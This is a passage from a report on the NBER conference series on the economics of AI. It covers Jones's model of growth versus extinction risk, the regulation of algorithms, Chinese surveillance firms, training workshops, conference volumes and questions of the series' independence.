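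Other forecasts also use the scores. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, for example, combines them with wages to estimate how much of the economy AI could affect. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call the original work a genuine contribution but object to how central the 2023 scores have become in policy debates. They want policymakers to use more kinds of evidence, consult workers, and prepare for several outcomes instead of trying to predict one. The scores are also dated, because the annotators judged tasks against models from the GPT-3.5 generation, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

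### Growth versus existential risk

Charles Jones of Stanford spoke directly after Cook. In his paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, he assumes that AI could make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone, and calculates how long a society should keep using it.

In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society picks a number of years, *T*, after which it stops. It chooses *T* to maximize

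(chance of survival) × (well-being at the consumption level reached)

In Jones's example, each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything. The gain justifies the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times (10% ÷ 1%) a year's consumption. Jones puts the current value at about six times, so society should start using AI. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

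How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an additional dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. Jones's assumptions then give these results:

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
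|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

So a society with a γ of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and a society with a γ of 2 would stop within five years. Economists regard both values as reasonable. The outcomes differ so much because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, raising consumption from today's level to an unlimited amount increases well-being by only a sixth in this example, so a society would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction in a single gamble for unlimited wealth.

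The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the cutoff falls from ten to five. That is below the current value of six, so society should never start, whatever γ is.

Jones then adds the possibility that AI cures diseases. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, so even cautious people would accept a much larger risk of extinction to live much longer.

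Nobody knows the true yearly risk, so the model cannot be used to decide whether to stop. It is more useful for explaining why two people disagree, since they may share a forecast of the danger and differ only about the value of becoming richer. A more serious limitation is that one decision-maker in the model chooses for everyone. In practice, competing companies and governments decide, and each gets much of the benefit of going faster while the risk falls on the whole world.

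### Political economy in 2024

The 2024 meeting was about such conflicts of interest. The NBER's program includes economists as well as political scientists such as Joshua Tucker, Vasiliki Fouka and Janice Stein.

Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess studied how a regulator should supervise an algorithm, such as a lender's, that is too complicated to understand fully. They argue that allowing only simple algorithms wastes accuracy when complex ones are much better and the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's. Requiring an explanation of the algorithm's average behavior also works poorly, because the average can hide the behavior that worries the regulator. In their model, the regulator does better to check directly for the likely abuse, such as a gap in refusals between racial groups. This partly answers Cook, who had hoped for explainable AI. An explanation may help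 an applicant appeal but still be a poor tool for regulating the lender.

Maria Petrova, Gregor Schubert, Bledi Taska and Pinar Yildirim used the résumés of about 16 million Americans to estimate what each occupation is worth over a lifetime, including the better jobs it can lead to. Industrial robots lowered this career value, and areas where it fell voted more for Donald Trump in 2016. Automation can therefore hurt workers who keep their jobs and their pay, by eliminating the jobs they could have moved up to. The evidence is about robots, so it can only suggest what AI might do.

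Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spoke on military and national power. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre had named data, computing power, talent and institutions as the areas in which countries compete over AI. The economic historian Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos were the discussants. The next morning, Bryony Reich presented a paper on AI and nation building, the process by which governments give a population a shared identity.

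Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, gave the keynote speech, which the bank published as *Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banking* (2024). Macklem warned the audience to distrust anyone who claimed to know where AI would lead. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise productivity by 9% over ten years. A similar gain in Canada would add about $4,000 a year to average income. He also cited Daron Acemoglu, who expected a much smaller effect.

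Macklem said that AI could raise inflation at first, because companies spend on data centers, electricity and specialists before the productivity gains arrive. Higher productivity should eventually hold prices down. Companies that rely heavily on digital technology also change their prices more often, which could make inflation less stable.

Macklem saw little sign that AI was reducing total employment. Jobs in computer systems design and related services had grown by 48% in Canada since the end of 2019, compared with 6% in the rest of the economy. These workers build and install the technology, so their job growth is weak evidence about workers who compete with it. Macklem acknowledged that AI could eventually destroy more jobs than it creates. In October 2025, he said that AI could eliminate many existing jobs and that companies were adopting it faster than earlier technologies of its kind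 (Escoto, 2025, *BoC's Macklem says AI could bring both economic benefit and harm*).

### Chinese AI and the 2026 call for papers

China had come up at the conferences long before it became a theme. In 2019, Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong presented a way to use machine learning to predict changes in Chinese policy. The most important forerunner was a 2020 paper by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman about Chinese companies that make facial recognition software.

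Such software needs many pictures of faces, and China's police have them. A company that wins a police contract may be allowed to train its programs on the police's video. Using data doesn't use them up, so the company could then apply what it has built to a product for shops or banks. Economists call the savings from such reuse economies of scope. But government work could also keep the company's engineers too busy to develop anything else, so the overall effect on commercial products could be positive or negative.

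Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared government contracts that gave companies access to more government data with contracts that gave access to less. Comparing winners with losers would not have isolated the effect of data, because any government contract brings money and prestige. They measured data access by the local police's capacity to collect surveillance video. According to the NBER abstract, companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce more software for both government and commercial use. In the *Review of Economic Studies* version (2023), they confirm the commercial effect and describe it as substantial.

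The researchers also modeled the policy implications. A government that collects more data can push innovation toward products that use such data, whether its aim is industrial policy or only surveillance. Privacy rules can push innovation away from those products. More innovation of this kind isn't necessarily good for the public, because the surveillance itself does harm.

Facial recognition is close to an ideal case for the argument because the state owns the best data. Language models are trained largely on text that companies can collect themselves, so government data may have mattered less to the Chinese AI companies that became prominent after 2022. Beraja and Yuchtman returned in 2024 with a paper on innovation when ownership of a new resource is disputed.

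In its call for the 2026 conference, the NBER asked for research on the creation, use and regulation of AI in China and for comparisons with other countries. The theme was loose, since only the first of the 14 suggested topics mentions China. The others include trade, inequality, national security and market design.

Under the call, completed papers were due in June, and authors would hear in early July whether they had a place. Researchers without NBER ties and those early in their careers could apply, and the organizers would invite every co-author of a chosen paper. Overviews that propose a research agenda were also eligible, as in 2017. The papers the organizers chose may have had a different balance from what they asked for in the call.

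## What the series added to the research field: training, books and further meetings, 2018 to 2026

The Toronto conferences trained newcomers, produced books that others teach from, brought papers to a wider audience and prompted further meetings. All of these can help build a research field, but it is less clear how much of this would have happened without the conferences.

### Workshops for graduate students

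The organizers held a Young Scholars Workshop on the day before the main conference in 2018, 2019 and 2020. According to the NBER's program, the 2018 workshop opened with Agrawal explaining why the economics of AI needed a research agenda. Goldfarb then introduced the field, Benjamin Jones lectured on growth, Gans on prediction and judgment, and Erik Brynjolfsson on work. The students led an hour-long activity and then gave presentations, and all five lecturers commented.

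In 2019 people from outside the organizing group gave most of the lectures. Pascual Restrepo lectured on new tasks, David Autor on the geography of wages, and Chad Syverson on productivity, while Tucker covered algorithmic bias. A 90-minute group exercise replaced the presentations.

The 2020 workshop was held on Zoom. The NBER's *Young Scholars Workshop on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the introduction and three chapters of the 2019 conference volume as required reading. Mara Lederman, a colleague of the organizers in Toronto, lectured on machine learning in economic research. According to Digitopoly, Lederman had argued at the previous year's conference that economists should study how better prediction changes decisions and markets rather than spend time on contests between prediction methods. Her reason was that economists are better placed than other researchers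 to study those effects.

A similar day preceded the 2021 conference. EconBiz lists that day under its new name, *Doctoral Student Workshop on Economics of Artificial Intelligence 2021* (2021). By 2023 the NBER had merged its AI and digitization groups, and Goldfarb and Tucker taught a joint tutorial at the Rotman School the day before that year's conference.

In their slides in *Digital Economics and AI* (2023), Goldfarb and Tucker give an intellectual reason for the merger, in addition to the Sloan Foundation's financial one. The two groups increasingly studied the same topics, such as platforms, privacy, discrimination and jobs. The slides also apply one framework to both fields, in which digital technology made it cheaper to search for information, copy it, send it, track people's behavior and verify who they are. Each change raises a question about AI. Tracking, for example, raises the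 question of privacy and surveillance, and copying raises that of copyright. Goldfarb and Tucker told the students that there had "never been a better time to be in this field", because so many of its questions were new.

Some of this training began before the AI series, since the reading lists in *Digitization Course Syllabi* show that the NBER's digitization group was already running a course of this kind in 2015. The AI conferences later supplied the course with material, and the NBER's reading list for early 2018 required papers from the 2017 meeting before the book had come out.

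The workshop programs do not list the students, so it is hard to follow their careers. Lingwei Cheng, a doctoral student in public policy, took the 2020 workshop and described it in a blog post, *Accepted to 2020 NBER conference on Economics of AI PhD workshop*. The post sorts the field into AI as a general purpose technology, the future of work, competition and antitrust, decision-making, and machine learning as a tool for evaluating policies. This is close to the 2017 agenda, so the workshop seems to have passed the organizers' view of the field on to at least one student. Cheng went on to study the fairness of algorithms in public policy, though one day of lectures is unlikely to explain that choice.

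More is known about early attendees of the main conference. The NBER's list for 2019 includes Michael Webb, Katherine Stapleton, Ruyu Chen and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. Webb and Stapleton presented a paper on automation and trade in 2020, and that year's workshop recommended another of Webb's papers to its students. Chen later co-wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the study of young workers' employment. Dell'Acqua was lead author of "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier", a well-known 2023 experiment on AI and knowledge workers. The conference may have helped them, or its organizers may have invited people who were already promising.

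### The three conference volumes

The first volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, has 24 chapters and seven comments from discussants. Tyler Cowen's chapter on neglected questions is five pages long, and the chapter on growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones is 46 (Agrawal and colleagues). The range reflects the open-ended invitation of 2017.

The second volume came from the 2022 health care day. In it, health economists, physicians, philosophers and legal scholars ask why hospitals and doctors have been slow to adopt AI. Agrawal and colleagues group the barriers into incentives, management, data and regulation.

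The third book, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, covers regulation, military power and political identity, the subjects of the 2024 meeting. It mixes statistical studies and theory with looser essays, and Paul Scharre's chapter is a transcript of his talk. The editors say this is because the field is young and has little data. In one of the statistical chapters, Mansell and co-authors find that Canadians on both the far left and the far right are more skeptical of AI than others, while traditional conservatives support it most. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors model how personalized news feeds polarize voters. They conclude that competition between platforms would not solve the problem, but rules requiring more varied feeds could reduce it. The political scientist Joshua Tucker, commenting on the related talk, said it was unclear who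 would campaign for such rules.

In the introduction to the third volume, Agrawal and colleagues write that several chapters of the first have become "standard readings in many PhD curricula". Course lists give this some support:

- In spring 2024, Brynjolfsson (2024), in *The AI Awakening*, a Stanford course, assigned three chapters, all of them optional. Brynjolfsson co-wrote one of the three.
- Beraja, Farronato and colleagues, in *Digital Economics and the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a course for the American Economic Association, had three required readings, one of which was the volume's introduction. Goldfarb and Tucker were two of the four teachers, and one or both of them had a hand in writing each of the three readings.
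- Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a two-week summer course in 2025, assigned the chapter on growth and apparently two others. Of its 48 students, 32 were in or about to start an economics PhD.

The summer course is the best evidence of the three because Phil Trammell, who gave most of its lectures, did not write for the volume. It is still linked to the series, since Brynjolfsson directs the lab that ran it. These lists make it plausible that specialists commonly read a few chapters, mainly on growth, productivity and automation. But there are too few lists, and they are too closely tied to the series, to support the word "many".

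Citation counts do not settle the matter either. RePEc, a database of economics research, lists about 25 works that cite the volume's introduction, including one by the organizers. But researchers usually cite the chapter they used rather than the introduction, and citations measure use in research more than in teaching.

Two economists reviewed the growth chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in detail for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of existing papers. One of them, Trammell, wrote that the chapter's basic model "deserves a place in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory". Trammell also found more mistakes than usual in the chapter and thought it covered too much.

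The other reviewer, Seth Benzell, had attended the 2019 conference. Benzell thought the chapter largely succeeded in setting an agenda but objected to its assumption that people always save the same share of income. In Benzell's own work, young people save out of their wages and retired people spend their savings. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so total saving and investment fall. In some cases this harm outweighs the benefits of automation, and later generations end up poorer. The growth chapter's model excludes this outcome because it holds the saving rate fixed.

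### The 2025 workshop on transformative AI

Brynjolfsson opened the September 2025 workshop at Stanford by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists. One description of such AI was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The papers therefore examine what would follow if it arrived, with little discussion of whether or when it will.

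Restrepo's paper, "We Won't be Missed", separates essential work from accessory work, which the economy can grow without. According to the introduction by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, Restrepo finds that wages may end up equal to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. In an invented example, wages total 20 in an economy with an output of 40, and the computing to replace everybody would also cost 20. If AI then raises output to 1,000 and that computing cost stays the same, wages stay at 20, and labor's share of income drops from 50% to 2%. Nobody earns less than before, but almost all the growth goes to the owners of computers and other capital.

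Sam Manning, a co-author of *GPTs are GPTs*, presented a paper with Tomás Aguirre that estimates how well American workers could cope with losing their jobs to AI, which the exposure scores did not measure. They found that many of the most exposed workers are well placed to adapt, but about 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have both high exposure and a low capacity to adapt.

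Charles Jones returned to the danger of extinction, which he had modeled for the 2023 conference, and asked how much to spend on reducing it. He started from what people pay to avoid smaller risks of death. If someone values their life at $10 million, a typical American figure, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Safety spending would remove only part of the risk, so the best amount is lower. Jones's main estimate is about 16% of GDP a year, and under most assumptions the best amount is likely above 1%. The answer depends heavily on how much each dollar would reduce the danger, which nobody knows.

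The NBER dates the workshop's book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026), to September 4, 2026. The workshop drew on the same community as the conference series. At least ten of the book's 16 papers have an author who also wrote for the 2019 volume. Joseph Stiglitz, Susan Athey, Betsey Stevenson, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones all wrote for both books.

### Who ran the NBER's other meetings

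The organizers of the Toronto conferences also ran much of the NBER's other work on AI, but not all of it.

| Meeting | Organizers |
|---|---|
| Young Scholars Workshop, 2018 to 2020 | Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb, Tucker |
| Summer Institute meeting on digital economics and AI, July 2023 | Brynjolfsson, Goldfarb, Tucker |
| Tutorial on digital economics and AI, September 2023 | Goldfarb, Tucker |
| Tutorial on digital economics and AI, February 2025 | Chiara Farronato, Goldfarb, Tucker |
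| Workshop on transformative AI, September 2025 | Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Korinek |
| AI and Economic Measurement, May 2026 | Brynjolfsson, Karen Dynan |

The tutorial now takes place at Stanford in February. The NBER's 2026 call, *Digital Economics and AI Tutorial*, invites applications from economics students who have finished at least two years of PhD courses. Participants can also attend the research meeting that follows. The NBER pays part of their hotel costs, but they pay for their own travel, which probably favors students from well-funded departments.

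The NBER describes the subject of its *AI and Economic Measurement* meeting as how AI is changing the way economists collect data, build statistics and evaluate policy. That subject was the fourth theme of the 2017 agenda. The program also includes papers that measure AI itself, such as "What Work Does Generative AI Do?". None of the Toronto organizers ran the meeting. Its sponsors included Microsoft, the National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, as well as Sloan.

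### Where the 2020 papers appeared

The NBER's program for 2020 has 15 papers. At least nine have since appeared in journals, some under new titles:

| Subject | Journal | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Knee pain in underserved patients | *Nature Medicine* | 2021 |
| AI and online job postings | *Journal of Labor Economics* | 2022 |
| Markets for personal data | *RAND Journal of Economics* | 2022 |
| Automation and labor's share of income | *Review of Economic Dynamics* | 2022 |
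| Tax policies designed by AI | *Science Advances* | 2022 |
| Facial recognition companies in China | *Review of Economic Studies* | 2023 |
| Company reports written for machine readers | *Review of Financial Studies* | 2023 |
| AI and the production of knowledge | *Review of Financial Studies* | 2024 |
| Pricing software at German gas stations | *Journal of Political Economy* | 2024 |

This is a strong record, and the organizers evidently chose well, but it is weaker evidence of how much the conference improved the papers. The study of Chinese companies, for instance, was already an NBER working paper when its authors presented it. The journals range from finance to medicine, so someone who followed only one field would have missed most of the program.

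### Reasons to doubt a large effect

Some of the field's main ideas are older than the series. Acemoglu and Restrepo circulated their task-based model as an NBER working paper in 2016, a year before the first meeting. They and many of the other early speakers were already prominent and would have found an audience without the conferences.

ChatGPT then made AI an obvious subject for economists everywhere. Korinek's online course, *The Economics of AI*, has enrolled more than 18,000 people, compared with the roughly 120 who took part in the 2019 conference. The University of Chicago has a fellowship for researchers who study AI in the workplace, described in the Kenneth C. Griffin Applied Economics Incubator's *AI in the Workplace Fellows*. The Collège de France held a conference on the economics of AI in Paris in June 2025. Two of its speakers, Charles Jones and Noam Yuchtman, had presented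 in Toronto, so these efforts have some connection to the series, though they would probably exist without it.

The best argument for the series is that six of its meetings took place before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer economists worked on AI. By the end of 2022, a group of economists already knew one another's work, had a book to teach from, and had studied a language model in a real workplace. The series probably did more to speed up the field's start than to change its eventual size.

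### Openness and independence

NBER conferences and the student tutorial are by invitation, but the open call for the 2026 conference gives people with a finished paper a chance to attend. Outsiders could also watch the talks in at least some years. Cowen (2017) linked to videos of the first meeting. However, people watching a video can't ask questions or join the discussion, which is much of the reason to attend.

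The organizers also had several roles at once. Besides the introduction, Agrawal, Gans or Goldfarb co-wrote three of the 24 chapters in the first volume. Gans was the discussant for Jones's paper on existential risk in 2023, and each editor of the 2026 book co-wrote one of its chapters. The same few people chose the speakers, taught the students and edited the books, which gave their own account of AI an advantage. They still made room for disagreement, for example by holding a panel on Timothy Bresnahan's objections to the task-based model.

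Agrawal's position at the Creative Destruction Lab is a more direct conflict of interest. The Lab sponsored the first four meetings, and Agrawal is its paid director. The NBER's disclosure page for the 2026 book lists this role and his seats on the boards of two companies, Genpact and Sanctuary. There is no sign that the Lab influenced what anyone presented. The early programs included findings unwelcome to AI companies, such as the work on algorithmic collusion.

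Sponsors may have more influence over which questions get attention. In *NBER Opportunities for Researchers Studying Labor Market Impacts of AI*, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells AI tools to programmers, announced its support for research on AI's labor market effects. The NBER would reserve five places in each of the 2023 and 2024 tutorials for students interested in the subject and add a session on AI and knowledge work to the 2023 conference. The subject was plainly important, and researchers still had to apply through the NBER's usual calls, but GitHub had helped pay for the attention the subject received.

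Juan Mateos-Garcia fairly complained that political questions had dropped out by 2019, and the organizers later devoted the whole 2024 conference to them. A reader commenting on Cowen's 2017 post accused the speakers of "Boosterism" and of having no practical knowledge of AI. This criticism is less convincing, because the meeting had Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on a panel and Stiglitz speaking on inequality.

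Goldfarb and Tucker list "the absence of analysis untied to stakeholders" among the key topics in their 2023 slides, so they saw a lack of independent research on the subject. The NBER's rule against policy recommendations also serves independence, since it keeps authors from using the NBER's name to campaign for a law. The rule still leaves authors considerable room to support a policy. The introduction to the 2026 book says it will make no recommendations, but also that Jones's chapter gives policymakers a rigorous justification for "substantial safety investments".
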